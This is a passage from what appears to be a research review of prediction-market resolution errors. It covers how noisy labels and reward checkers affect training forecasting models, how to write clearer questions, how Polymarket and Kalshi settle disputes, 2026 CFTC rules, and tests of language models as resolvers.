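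Grading adds its own errors, because a program has to check whether the model's answer means the same as the recorded one. The small model that graded answers during training agreed with the one used for testing about 97% of the time, and manual checks found both accurate in at least 95% of cases. Up to one reward in 20 could therefore be wrong even if every label is right.

Chandak and colleagues were stricter with their test set. They started with 1,000 questions, kept those that a model with web search could answer, and had the model look for the earliest date when each answer was known. They then reviewed the remaining questions by hand, which left 302. For a second test, on the FutureX benchmark, they used only the 86 resolved questions that were in English and had non-numerical answers. The extra care makes sense because a wrong label in a test set affects every model's score and so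 matters more than one wrong label among thousands in training.

### Lower weights

A trainer can give a doubtful question less weight instead of dropping it. This assumes that someone can tell which labels are doubtful, and that better labels exist for similar questions. Suppose a tenth of the labels on some subject are doubtful, and 30% of the reliable labels are Yes, but errors raise that share to 60% among the doubtful ones. If all labels have full weight, the best-scoring forecast is 33%. Halving the weight of the doubtful labels lowers it to 31.6%, and dropping them lowers it to 30%.

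If every label on a subject is doubtful, lowering the weights doesn't help. With the resolver who misses 40% of obscure official decisions, the best-scoring forecast stays at 30% whatever the weight, and the model takes longer to learn it when the weight is lower.

It is also hard to choose the weights before a dispute occurs. Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could tell 549 disputed Polymarket events from 549 undisputed ones by reading the rules and descriptions, and found only weak signals in the text. Once a question has resolved, its dispute history is a better guide, but it does not reveal errors that nobody challenged.

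Anyone using standard GRPO should apply the weight after dividing by the standard deviation, because the division cancels a weight applied to the rewards beforehand.

### Fractional labels

A doubtful resolution can have a label between 0 and 1. With the Brier score, a label of 0.7 has the same average effect on training as a mix of 70% Yes labels and 30% No labels. If seven of ten independent reviewers choose Yes, 0.7 is a reasonable label, provided their disagreement reflects how unclear the case is rather than how carefully they read it.

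A 50-50 payout doesn't provide such a probability, because it is a rule for dividing money when no answer is acceptable. *Augur* (2015) describes an early blockchain-based prediction market. When an Augur market resolves as Invalid, it pays the same amount for every possible outcome, so each outcome gets 50% if there are two and 20% if there are five, even when the event is the same.

Treating the payout as a probability does the most harm when the event was unlikely. Suppose an underdog has a 2% chance of winning a match, the organizers cancel it, and the market pays 50-50. For a model that forecasts 2%, a label of 0.5 pushes the forecast up 24 times as hard as a No label pushes it down, so it would take 24 losses by such underdogs to offset one cancelled match.

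A fractional label can be right when an event partly happened. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) mentions the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, where Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners but Polymarket's system could mark only one outcome as true. For a question about who will win, a label of 0.5 for each player describes the result better than a single winner, but if the question is whether Carlsen will be among the winners, the label should be 1.

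### The price before the dispute

Another option is to use the market price from just before the dispute as the label. This assumes that traders knew what had happened and were judging it by the written rules. The label can also depend heavily on when the price is taken. In the market on Strategy's May bitcoin sale, Yes cost about 10 cents before the company disclosed the sale, about 80 cents afterwards, and less than one cent once Polymarket had posted its note.

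The 10-cent price was a forecast made before traders had seen the evidence. A model trained on it would learn to imitate the market, as Levy's price-trained models did. The 80-cent price came after the evidence and is the most useful of the three, but traders were pricing the chance that Polymarket and UMA would accept the sale, which differs slightly from the chance that the sale met the rules. The final price almost entirely reflected the note.

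In a long dispute, the price may reflect almost entirely traders' guesses about the ruling, which makes it a poor label for a model that predicts events. A price can also be an estimate for a different question from the one in the market's title. Under Kalshi's terms for the Khamenei market, a well-informed price was an estimate of the chance that he would leave office, given that he didn't die first.

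### Resolving the question again

Resolving disputed questions a second time is usually the best option, and it takes little enough time to be practical. At dispute rates of 0.3% to 1%, a set of 10,000 Polymarket questions contains 30 to 100 disputed ones. The FutureSearch expert averaged 13 minutes per question. At that rate, reviewing the disputed ones would take about 7 to 22 hours, though they are probably harder than average.

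The reviewer needs the rule text as it stood when forecasters made their predictions, and ideally shouldn't see the official answer. A second resolution helps only if the new resolver is more accurate than the first or makes different mistakes. In the project by Bosse and colleagues, the Gemini 3 Pro agents would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. Claude Opus 4.5, which decided the questions those agents disagreed on, made all five annulments.

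Reviewing only one kind of answer can create a new bias. If the reviewer checks only the Noes, every mistaken change turns a correct No into a Yes. A dataset builder should therefore send a sample of both Yeses and Noes for review, including some that nobody disputed.

Even a perfect second resolution can lower a model's test score. A reviewer who follows the original rule would probably label the Strategy question Yes. If the test uses Polymarket's resolutions, a model trained on the reviewer's label has learned an answer that the test marks wrong.

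### Correcting the reward

If the error rates are known, a trainer can change the reward instead of the labels. Cai and colleagues developed two ways of doing this for mathematics, where a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In their main simulation, the program accepts 10% of wrong answers (*r*₀) and rejects 20% of right ones (*r*₁).

Their backward correction replaces each observed reward *R* with

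(*R* − *r*₀) / (1 − *r*₀ − *r*₁).

An accepted answer now gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.286, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. The program accepts 80% of right answers, so their average reward is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. It accepts 10% of wrong answers, so their average reward is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. A perfect checker would give the same averages.

The forward correction needs only *r*₁. It gives an accepted answer a weight of *r*₁, or 0.2, and a rejected answer a weight of *r*₁ − 1, or −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for right answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong answers. On average, training has no direct effect on right answers and makes wrong ones less likely, which indirectly makes right ones more likely. This version also avoids dividing by a number that gets close to zero when errors are common.

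To estimate *r*₁ during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600. If the language model reviews 60 of the rejected answers and finds that 10 were correct, the checker probably rejected about 100 correct answers in total. The estimate of *r*₁ is then 100/(100 + 400), or 20%. This assumes that the language model is right and that the checker never accepts a wrong answer.

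The next table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests. "Second opinions" means that the trainers restored the reward for overturned answers but made no other correction.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as checker | Second opinions | Second opinions and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
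| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction added 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points over the plain checker. Second opinions alone made three of the four models worse, perhaps because the second model's mistakes could only turn a rejection into an acceptance.

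Both corrections also helped when the error rates varied. In one simulation, the program rejected 5% of right answers in standard formats and 45% of those in other formats. Uncorrected training lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with each of the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%, respectively.

Knowing the error rates may not explain all of this improvement. With constant error rates, uncorrected rewards average 0.8 for right answers and 0.1 for wrong ones, so training favors right answers anyway. Cai and colleagues point out that standard GRPO's centering and division would cancel a correction that only shifts and rescales the rewards. They therefore passed the corrected values directly to the training update, and skipping the normalization may itself have helped. The forward correction's results also changed little when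 they gave it somewhat wrong error rates. Zhu and Kang tested a correction by Cai and colleagues on wrong labels and found no benefit.

### Could forecasters use the same correction?

A correction has more to do in forecasting, because label errors change which forecast scores best. With the Brier reward, Liu and Chen's corrected score amounts to replacing the label *y* with

(*y* − *r*₀) / (1 − *r*₀ − *r*₁),

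apart from a constant that disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Here *r*₀ and *r*₁ are again the rates of false Yeses and false Noes. If both are 2%, a Yes becomes 1.02 and a No becomes −0.02. For the resolver who misses 40% of obscure official decisions, a Yes becomes 1.67 and a No stays at 0. Since 30% of those labels are Yes, their average is 0.5 again, which is the true probability. The cost is noisier training, because the variance of the labels is 2.3 times what it would be with correct ones.

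Correcting the logarithmic score is riskier because, after a No, the corrected reward grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero. The trainer therefore has to limit how extreme the forecasts can be.

The forward correction doesn't carry over directly, because it assumes that each answer is either right or wrong. It could still help with grading written answers, as in OpenForesight, where a program can mistakenly accept one of the model's answers and grade the others correctly. A wrong label in the dataset, by contrast, affects the grading of all the model's answers to that question.

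Dataset builders could estimate the rates for Yes/No questions by checking a random sample of labels. Suppose a set has 3,000 Yes labels, all correct, and 7,000 No labels. A reviewer checks 500 random No labels and finds that 24 should be Yes. That suggests the set missed about 336 events, or 10% of those that happened, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 13%. The review would take 108 hours at the FutureSearch expert's pace. The builders would also need to check the Yes labels.

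A single audit is enough to estimate the error rates of forecasting labels, because the labels are fixed before training starts. In mathematics, the checker's error rates can shift as a model changes how it writes its answers, so Cai and colleagues had to keep updating their estimate.

But when errors cluster by subject, the correction requires a separate error rate for each subject, which multiplies the work. If an audit finds that a resolver misses 40% of obscure official decisions, it makes more sense to resolve those questions again from the official registers than to train on corrected labels of 1.67. Correcting the reward is most useful when a subject has too many questions to resolve again and its error rate is high enough to matter.

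### What to record

All of these methods depend on information that many datasets omit. Jia and colleagues' Polymarket records include more than most, with the rule text, who proposed and disputed each answer, and the final settlement. Updates to a market's description overwrite the earlier version, but researchers can sometimes recover the older wording by comparing the description with the separate copy of the rules in the text sent to the oracle.

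A record for training should contain at least the following:

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Rule text | The full criteria when the question opened |
| Versions | Each later change or clarification, with its time and author |
| Dates | When forecasting closed, when the event happened, when the first report appeared, and when the question resolved |
| Dispute history | Each proposal, challenge and vote, or "unknown" if the log is missing |
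| Resolver | The person, committee, vote or program, including the program's version |
| Evidence | Archived copies of the sources used |
| Official resolution | Yes, No, 50-50, ambiguous or annulled, with the stated reason |
| Training label | The value used, its weight, and who or what chose it |
| Related questions | Others that depend on the same event or reading of the rules |

Event and resolution dates need separate fields because a market can resolve long after its event. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) therefore dates each event by the first web report that meets the market's rule. Without that date, a dataset may include forecasting questions whose answers were already in the news.

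A training set also needs a separate value for a missing dispute log. Otherwise a program could count every market without a log as undisputed, and about a third of the markets Mahrous studied had none.

In the record for Strategy's May market, the official resolution would be No, and the versions of the rule would include a clarification posted on June 1, after the deadline. A reviewer applying the original rule could enter Yes as the training label. Someone training a model to trade could use the official resolution instead.

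## How far can better question writing prevent the problem?

Careful writing can prevent many of the failures caused by vague terms, missing sources and loose deadlines. It can't help when nobody can establish the facts, and some questions will still fail because of events the writer didn't foresee.

### The rules and what they prevent

Metaculus asks writers to check whether someone who could see the whole future could answer the question from its criteria, without asking what the writer meant. It credits this test to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails this test, because countries now often fight without declaring war.

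The writer can define such a term or replace it with something easier to check. Bosse and colleagues suggested that their question-writing agents could ask whether China or Taiwan will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, rather than whether the two will go to war. "Missile" is easier to define than "war", but the question would then resolve No if there were only a naval blockade. Metaculus discourages questions that depend on someone choosing particular words, such as when a losing presidential candidate will concede, because politicians under pressure often speak vaguely.

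Naming a source in the question keeps people from checking different facts. Kalshi and Polymarket both run markets on New York's highest temperature. According to *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026), Kalshi uses a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses measurements from LaGuardia Airport, and the two readings often differ. The two markets can therefore give opposite answers and both be right. If neither had named a station, traders could have argued for either reading. Kalshi's market on the "top-ranked" Claude model did not name a source. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* points out that AI rankings can disagree on a given day, so the answer depended on which ranking Kalshi picked.

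The source also has to be available when the question resolves. FutureSearch told its agents not to rely on sources such as a consultancy's report that global AI investment had passed $150 billion, because the firm might never publish that number or might publish it too late. Regular statistical releases are safer, and a fallback source helps if they stop.

Dates need a year and a time zone, and FutureSearch also requires a start date. Without a start date, readers have to use common sense to exclude the 1945 detonations from a question about a nuclear detonation in Japan. Questions should also set a deadline for evidence that the event happened in time. For Strategy's May bitcoin sale, the question could have included a sentence accepting company filings published by June 30.

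Writers also need to choose between first and revised figures. Suppose a question is about whether unemployment will exceed 5% in November. If the statistics agency first publishes 5.1% and later revises it to 5.0%, the answer is Yes by the first figure and No by the revised one. Either choice works if the criteria state it. The choice matters more in FutureSearch's questions than in most, because its agents had instructions to set thresholds where the outcome was most uncertain. This makes forecasts more informative, but it also puts more outcomes so close to the threshold that a revision or rounding could change the answer.

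A question needs a practical way to establish either answer. In Metaculus' question about withdrawals from FTX, nobody could rule out every small withdrawal. The writer could have specified that the question would resolve No if none of three listed news agencies had reported a withdrawal by January 15. The question would then resolve No even if an unreported withdrawal had occurred, but forecasters would know that from the start.

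Finally, the writer should specify what happens if an assumption fails. In the earlier example of a ministry's price survey, the writer could add that the question is void if no August figure appears by October 31. That works if the ministry abolishes the survey for reasons unrelated to prices. If the ministry might suppress the figure because prices rose, the clause would mostly void questions that should resolve Yes, so a second source is better. A precise fallback can still be useless. If the ministry changes its method in July, for example, a rule to use the last figure from the old method would resolve a question about August with data from an earlier month.

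### Rewriting the cultured-meat bet

Gil describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris that illustrates these rules. Its terms required that, by the end of 2021, there be a restaurant that "regularly sells" a dish "primarily made of" a cultured animal product for less than $100.

One strong candidate was a chicken nugget in Singapore, described in *cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (2021), a review of the industry's forecasts. A private members' club called 1880 first sold it on December 19, 2020. The nugget was about 70% cultured meat, and two nugget dishes cost about $17. The club later offered it only as takeaway, and said it had ten portions a week, for Thursday lunches. A volunteer working with the review's author tried twice to order some and failed. By October 2021 the club had stopped offering the nuggets because of production delays, but hoped to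 bring them back by the end of the year.

The price clearly met the terms, but most of the other conditions were open to argument. The table suggests replacements.

| Original wording | What was unclear | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "restaurant" | Whether a members' club or a takeaway service counts | A business that sells prepared food to any paying adult, to eat in or take away |
| "sells" | Whether a test kitchen that gives the meat away counts | Charges a menu price above zero and below US$100, before tax |
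| "regularly" | Whether ten portions every Thursday are enough | Offers the dish at least once a week for eight weeks in a row |
| "by the end of 2021" | Whether the dish must still be on sale at the end | The eight weeks fall anywhere between January 1, 2017, and December 31, 2021 (UTC) |
| "primarily made of" | Whether this means half of the dish or half of its meat | At least half of the meat, by weight, comes from cells grown outside an animal |

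The new version also needs rules on evidence. The restaurant's menus and announcements and reports in major news outlets would count, and the answer would be No if none of these showed eight weeks of sales by January 31, 2022. If the seller kept the recipe secret, a dish sold as cultured meat would count unless published evidence showed that less than half of its meat was cultured. Voiding the bet because the recipe was secret would remove only cases in which a dish had gone on sale.

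The phrase "by the end of 2021" may have mattered most. If an earlier run of sales was enough, the nugget was a good reason to resolve the question Yes. If the dish had to be on sale at the end of the year, a Yes depended on whether the club brought it back. Gil's account is dated July 2021, so the arbiter seems to have ruled before the deadline. An early ruling makes sense only if earlier sales were enough, which suggests a Yes, though Gil doesn't name the winner.

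Under the new criteria, the answer would depend on whether non-members could order the nugget for eight weeks in a row. Old menus might not show this, but it is a question of fact that a resolver can investigate. The rewrite also benefits from hindsight. A careful writer in 2016 could have spotted the problem with "regularly", but could hardly have foreseen that a members' club would sell takeaway nuggets on Thursdays.

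Dropping a difficult word, such as "regularly", is often easier than defining it. The title of Metaculus' *A restaurant serving cultured meat by 2021?* (2017) doesn't include that word, and the question resolved Yes on the day of the first sale in Singapore. But one sale of a nugget, at a loss to its maker, is weak evidence that cultured meat has become a normal product. A later question, Metaculus' *When will a restaurant first serve clean-meat products containing ≥20% clean meat*, is a closer test of that because it sets a maximum price of $3 per 100 grams.

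### The letter and the spirit

Question writers disagree about what should happen when the exact words of a question and its evident purpose point to different answers.

The argument for resolving a question by its wording is that forecasters then know what they are forecasting. If the resolver can depart from the wording, forecasters have to predict the resolver's judgment. Gil notes that many forecasters find this less interesting, and that the extra uncertainty deters cautious ones. Discretion also lets a corrupt resolver favor their own bets. Tradesports' spokesman defended its North Korean missile ruling by saying that the confirmation source was an integral part of what people had traded, and that traders were obliged to know the rules.

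The argument for resolving a question according to its purpose is that the asker wants to know about the event, not the wording. Suppose someone wants to know whether the US Congress will restrict buying guns on behalf of other people, and asks whether a specific numbered bill will pass. If Congress copies the bill's text into a larger law, the question resolves No on a strict reading, even though the restriction became law. Asking about "a bill such as this one" would cover that case, but people would then argue about which bills are similar enough.

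Precise rules can also be easier to exploit. Gil quotes an account of a Polymarket market on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The rules subtracted his total tweet count at the start of the week from the total at the end, so deleting old tweets lowered the result without changing how much he had tweeted that week. During a livestream, someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars and promised more if he deleted some tweets, and he did. At least one trader made $30,000 and another lost $15,000.

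Who loses from a mismatch depends on whether forecasters anticipate it. Gil suggests that traders in the North Korean market forecast the launch itself, so the person asking got useful probabilities and the traders lost money. After one such loss, traders will probably account for the confirmation rule, making the market less informative about launches.

One compromise is to follow the wording when it is clear and use the question's purpose only to choose between readings when it isn't. This would have given the same No in the missile case and let a resolver ask what traders meant by Zelenskyy's "suit". But people also disagree about whether wording is clear.

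Another option is to ask several precise questions about one vague subject. Metaculus suggests asking about the US's rank by GDP, the dollar's status as a reserve currency and the size of the national debt instead of asking whether the US will decline as a world power. If one of these is a bad measure, the others are still informative, though forecasters give each question less attention.

How strict the wording should be depends on who resolves the question. Loose wording can work among friends who trust their arbiter. A market with millions of dollars at stake and anonymous voters needs strict wording, because losing traders have little reason to trust anyone's account of what the question was intended to mean.

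### How FutureSearch filtered its drafts

Bosse and colleagues automated much of this checking. Their agents started from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, drafted 14,073 rough questions, and then rewrote each one with full criteria. Four other agents assessed every question:

| Check | What the agent considered | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Whether research would improve a forecast, and whether two good forecasters could reasonably be 20 points apart | "Great", the top of four grades |
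| Ambiguity | Whether terms, dates and thresholds were exact, whether a technicality could defeat the purpose, and whether ten readers of the source would agree | "Great" |
| Resolvability | Whether a free source would almost certainly exist and contain the required figure, and whether a person could find the answer in ten minutes | "Very certainly yes", meaning a chance above 95% |
| Forecast | How likely a Yes was, to identify trivial questions | Nothing |

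They had planned to remove questions with forecasts below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few. After they also removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, or 10.7% of the drafts.

The resolvability check required the agent to open the source and report its current value. This can expose a dead link, a paywall or a missing column, which someone reading only the criteria would overlook. Yet the check missed two questions in FutureSearch's audit whose sources didn't publish the required data. One of them failed because of the government shutdown, which a fallback in the criteria could have covered. Every question that expert forecasters rejected as flawed had also received the top grade for clarity.

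The audit didn't include rejected drafts, so these results show how good the surviving questions were but not how much the filters improved them. If 10% of the rejected drafts would have needed annulling, the filters were useful. If only 3% would have, the filters discarded thousands of questions without lowering the annulment rate. Resolving 300 rejected drafts by hand would give a rough estimate and take about 65 hours at the FutureSearch expert's pace.

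Platforms can also pay people to look for flaws. Gil reported in 2021 that Polymarket was offering bounties of hundreds of dollars for finding problems in its resolution criteria. That is a small expense compared with a dispute over a market worth millions.

### Can a reader see a dispute coming?

If bad wording causes disputes, a careful reader should be able to predict some of them from the rules. Wen and colleagues tested this with four language models and 1,098 Polymarket events. Half of the events had drawn a dispute, so random guessing would get 50% right. Each prompt contained only the event's rules and timestamps, along with 12 worked examples. The last column of the table is calculated from their other results.

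| Model | Correct answers | Share of disputed events flagged | Share of undisputed events flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.0% | 34% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 54.1% | 34% | 26% |
| Qwen-Max | 47.3% | 32% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 26% | 46% |

Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from events in the world, such as conflicting reports and slow official confirmation, and that the clarity of the rules isn't decisive, but the experiment is too weak to support this.

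GPT-4o scored 40%, which is more than six standard errors below the score near 50% expected if the rules and timestamps contained no information about disputes. Reversing all its answers would give 60%, which is better than Claude's score. The inputs therefore did contain some information about disputes, but GPT-4o interpreted it backwards. Some of this information may concern subject matter rather than wording, because Wen and colleagues picked the undisputed events at random without matching their topics to those of the disputed events. They also tried only one prompt design, so other examples or newer models might do much better.

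Disputes are also a poor measure of unclear wording. UMA has said that more than 80% of disputes are about timing, and many vague rules never lead to a dispute. Suppose unclear wording causes a fifth of disputes, and 5% of undisputed events have equally unclear rules. A model that identified unclear wording perfectly would flag 20% of the disputed events and 5% of the others, for a score of 57.5%. Claude might therefore have scored 57% even if it never misjudged the wording.

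Mahrous provides better evidence by comparing 1,634 disputed markets with 6,520 undisputed ones matched by topic, quarter and type of source. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the rules went with 23% higher odds of a dispute (95% interval 14% to 34%). If the effect compounds, rules written five grades higher have almost three times the odds. In a separate analysis that adjusted for topic and date, markets with no identifiable source had about five times the odds of a dispute compared with those settled by a mechanical data feed.

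These are associations, and harder rules may not cause the extra disputes. Complicated events need complicated rules, and the events themselves could lead to more disputes. Mahrous also found that markets with harder rules attract more trading, and heavily traded markets draw more disputes anyway. Markets with at least one clause about a special case, such as a postponed match, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute, but among those markets, more complete coverage of special cases went with lower odds. Mahrous' explanation is that writers add these clauses when they expect trouble. Deleting the clauses would probably increase disputes.

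Mahrous agrees with Wen and colleagues that nobody can yet predict which individual markets will be disputed. Even among the 5% of markets that Mahrous's model ranked as riskiest, only about 1.7% had a dispute. A platform could reasonably give those markets a second review, but it would be wrong to reject them all.

Many disputes need both ambiguous wording and an event that exposes the ambiguity. The word "suit" would have been clear enough if Zelenskyy had worn only military clothing or a tuxedo.

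### Repairs after trading starts

When a flaw gets past the writer, the platform can post a clarification. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by question creators on Polymarket up to the end of November 2025, covering 1,350 questions, or 0.7% of the total. That share is only a rough guide to how many questions had flaws, because creators may clarify rules that were already clear and miss unclear ones.

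Some of these questions had more than one oracle request because of a reset, so matching clarifications to requests gives 1,711 pairs:

| When the clarification came | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first request | 58 | 3.4% |
| After the request, before anyone proposed an answer | 1,426 | 83.3% |
| After the first proposal, before a dispute or the end of the challenge period | 17 | 1.0% |
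| After a reset, before the next proposal | 99 | 5.8% |
| After the next proposal | 60 | 3.5% |
| After the oracle had settled the request | 51 | 3.0% |

On Polymarket's newer contracts, the request normally opens when the market is set up, and the median wait for a proposal is two to nine days, depending on the contract type. The largest group in the table therefore covers most of the trading period. In about 13% of the pairs, someone had already proposed an answer. A question can have one settled request and another still open, so the 51 late cases don't show that Polymarket changed finished results.

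A clarification posted before anyone proposes an answer can still come after the event. Nechepurenko's data show when people proposed answers but not when the outcome became public, so the 83% group would include a note posted an hour after a company's filing if nobody had proposed an answer yet. Traders would have good reason to object to such a note, but few would mind one posted a month before the event to specify a time zone. The data also can't show whether clarifications prevent or provoke disputes, since creators tend to clarify questions that people are already arguing about.

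For the same reason, Metaculus discourages changing a question after it opens. Gil describes a fairer fix for sites that award points. The site closes the flawed question early, opens a corrected one, and later scores the old forecasts under the old criteria, so no forecast changes meaning after it is made. On a market, however, people still hold shares in the old question, and someone has to resolve it under the flawed text.

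## Who or what should decide the hard cases?

The hardest cases should probably go to a small panel of named people who have no money in the market and publish their reasons. Language models can settle many of the clear cases for about a cent each. Nobody has measured how often staff, experts, exchanges or token voters get hard cases wrong, so the argument for a panel rests on speed, cost, conflicts of interest and the chance of appeal.

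### Staff and named experts

Platform staff know the rules and see many similar cases, so they can treat them consistently. On a site that only awards points, they have little to gain from either answer. But they often resolve questions that they or their colleagues approved, which gives them a reason to overlook flaws in the wording. A forecaster who thinks a resolution is wrong usually has to persuade the same staff. On Metaculus, for example, administrators decide whether to re-resolve a question.

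An outside expert is more independent and may know the subject better. Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council of one or more people to make the final decision on some important questions that it might otherwise have to annul.

Expertise helps most when the difficulty is technical, such as whether a drug trial met its main goal, and less when a word has two ordinary meanings. The menswear expert's opinion of Zelenskyy's outfit supported both sides, and the arbiter of the cultured-meat bet was still unsure after ruling on it.

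That arbiter did have the advantage that both sides had agreed to the appointment. A platform can get some of this benefit by naming its panel before trading starts and banning the members from betting on the question. Traders then know whose judgment they are forecasting. But they also know whom to bribe or threaten, so a market with millions at stake might do better to draw three members at random from a published list after a dispute begins.

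Such a panel would be affordable. The hardest question in the FutureSearch audit took 55 minutes. If three experts each spent that long on a case at $100 an hour, the case would cost $275. Polymarket has recently had about 300 disputes a month, and sending them all to a panel would cost about $82,500 a month, a tiny fraction of the trading volume in those markets.

### Kalshi as its own judge

Kalshi makes these decisions itself. The terms of each contract name a source, such as a statistical agency, and Kalshi checks that source after the market closes. According to Kalshi's help page *Market Outcomes*, this takes from one hour to more than twelve, depending mostly on when the data arrive.

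Kalshi can send unclear cases to an Outcome Review Committee, which its January 2025 rulebook provides for (Kalshi, 2025). DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* describes it as a committee of the exchange's board that can make binding decisions. Traders have no right to a review. In one set of contract terms, Kalshi reserves the right to start one "at its sole discretion" before settlement.

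If Kalshi considers an outcome unresolvable, it can pay everyone according to the last traded price. This is usually fairer than UMA's 50-50 answer when one side was a long shot, because people holding 2-cent shares get 2 cents instead of 50. But a trader who expects this has a reason to manipulate the price just before trading stops.

After the dispute over Khamenei's death, Kalshi also gave itself the power to halt trading early. DeFi Rate quotes the amended rule, which applies when the exchange "reasonably believes" that the subject of a contract has died or is about to die. The change addresses the complaint that Kalshi had kept taking bets during the strikes.

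Kalshi charges fees whichever side wins, so it usually has less reason to favor Yes or No than a UMA voter who holds shares. But it has an interest in defending its own work, because it writes the contracts, advertises them and judges complaints about both. DeFi Rate notes that traders have no independent appeal, arbitration or ombudsman. They can sue, as two did over the Khamenei market, but a lawsuit makes little sense for someone who has lost $50.

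The exchange can also change its rules under time pressure. In its *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (October 28, 2025), Kalshi used an emergency power to amend election contracts it had already certified. Like a late clarification on Polymarket, such a change can alter what people have already bought.

Unlike UMA's voters, Kalshi answers to a regulator, the CFTC, that can overrule it. On July 12, 2026, Kalshi told the CFTC about an emergency rule that would forcibly close some existing trades. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) suspended the rule and directed Kalshi to fulfill open trades involving Michigan residents. That order dealt with a rule affecting a whole group of trades, so it doesn't mean that the CFTC will look into an individual trader's complaint about what counts as a suit.

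### What US regulators did in 2026

In March 2026, CFTC staff reminded exchanges that they are the frontline regulators of their own markets. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Staff Advisory and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) explains that the law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are not easy to manipulate, and to be able to prevent disruptions to cash settlement. Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* adds that the staff were particularly concerned about sports contracts that could depend on a player's injury or a fight.

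The CFTC also asked the public how its existing principles should apply to prediction markets. PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes regulations, lists dispute resolution among the topics of that request.

The CFTC's more detailed proposal in June, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), covers contracts that involve illegal activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming, which the agency can ban if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Whether a contract involves one of these depends on what settles it. A contract on how many touchdowns a player will score involves gaming because events in the game settle it, but a contract on attendance at the same game does not, because ticket buyers' decisions settle it. The resolution criteria can therefore determine how the CFTC treats a contract.

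The proposal also lists factors for judging the public interest, including whether the exchange has the capacity to administer the contracts. That factor could count against an exchange that can't settle them reliably.

The CFTC approved the final rule on December 4, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting* reports that in the rule, the CFTC warns against contracts on athletes' injuries, children's sports and violence between players. One person could deliberately cause the outcome of many such contracts, much as Soulja Boy did by deleting his tweets.

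The rule takes effect 60 days after publication. It governs which contracts US exchanges may list, so it can keep some easily manipulated questions off them. An exchange that lists a contract with an unclear word still has to decide what the word means. The same week, the CFTC proposed a separate rule on fraud and dishonest markets.

### Can a language model replace the vote?

Wen and colleagues tested whether language models with web search would reach the same answers as UMA on 259 Polymarket markets that had been disputed at least once and had since resolved. Five models answered each question three times, and the majority answer counted as the model's answer.

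| Model | Agreed with the official resolution | Most consistent across the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

The last column gives the share of markets that Wen and colleagues put in their top category for consistency. The first three models are only four markets apart, so their order means little.

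These markets were probably easier than the ones UMA's voters usually decide. A first dispute only resets a market, so some of these may never have gone to a vote. Wen and colleagues give an example of a typical history: a proposal, a dispute, another proposal and a resolution. If the first proposal was too early, the answer may have been obvious by the time of the second.

The models may also have seen the result. Wen and colleagues told them to search only for information from before UMA's decision, but only the prompt enforced this. A news story about the ruling would have given them the answer.

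It is also unclear how much better the models did than a simple rule. Wen and colleagues write that even the weakest model beat chance by a wide margin, but they don't report what share of the markets resolved No. If 70% did, a program that always answered No would have done almost as well as GPT-4o Search Preview.

But the most important limit is that agreeing with UMA isn't the same as being right. A model that refused to call the Ukraine minerals deal done before anyone had confirmed it would be marked wrong on a test like this. Suppose UMA's answers were right in 90% of the 259 markets. DeepSeek, which disagreed with UMA on 27 of them, could then have been right in about 80% to almost 100% of the markets, depending on which side was right in those 27. At the FutureSearch expert's pace, a person could have checked all 27 in about six hours.

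### Three models are barely better than one

Other researchers have tried to improve on a single model by combining several. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a Yale thesis from May 2026, Tarun Kota had three models resolve 1,189 questions from Kalshi. They were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a model from OpenAI, which the thesis calls GPT-5 Nano in some places and GPT-4o in others. For each question, all three read the same web sources, up to ten, and each gave a Yes or No with a confidence between 0 and 1.

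| Method | Agreed with Kalshi |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 81.24% |
| OpenAI's model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% |
| Majority of the three | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Majority after a debate | 76.11% |

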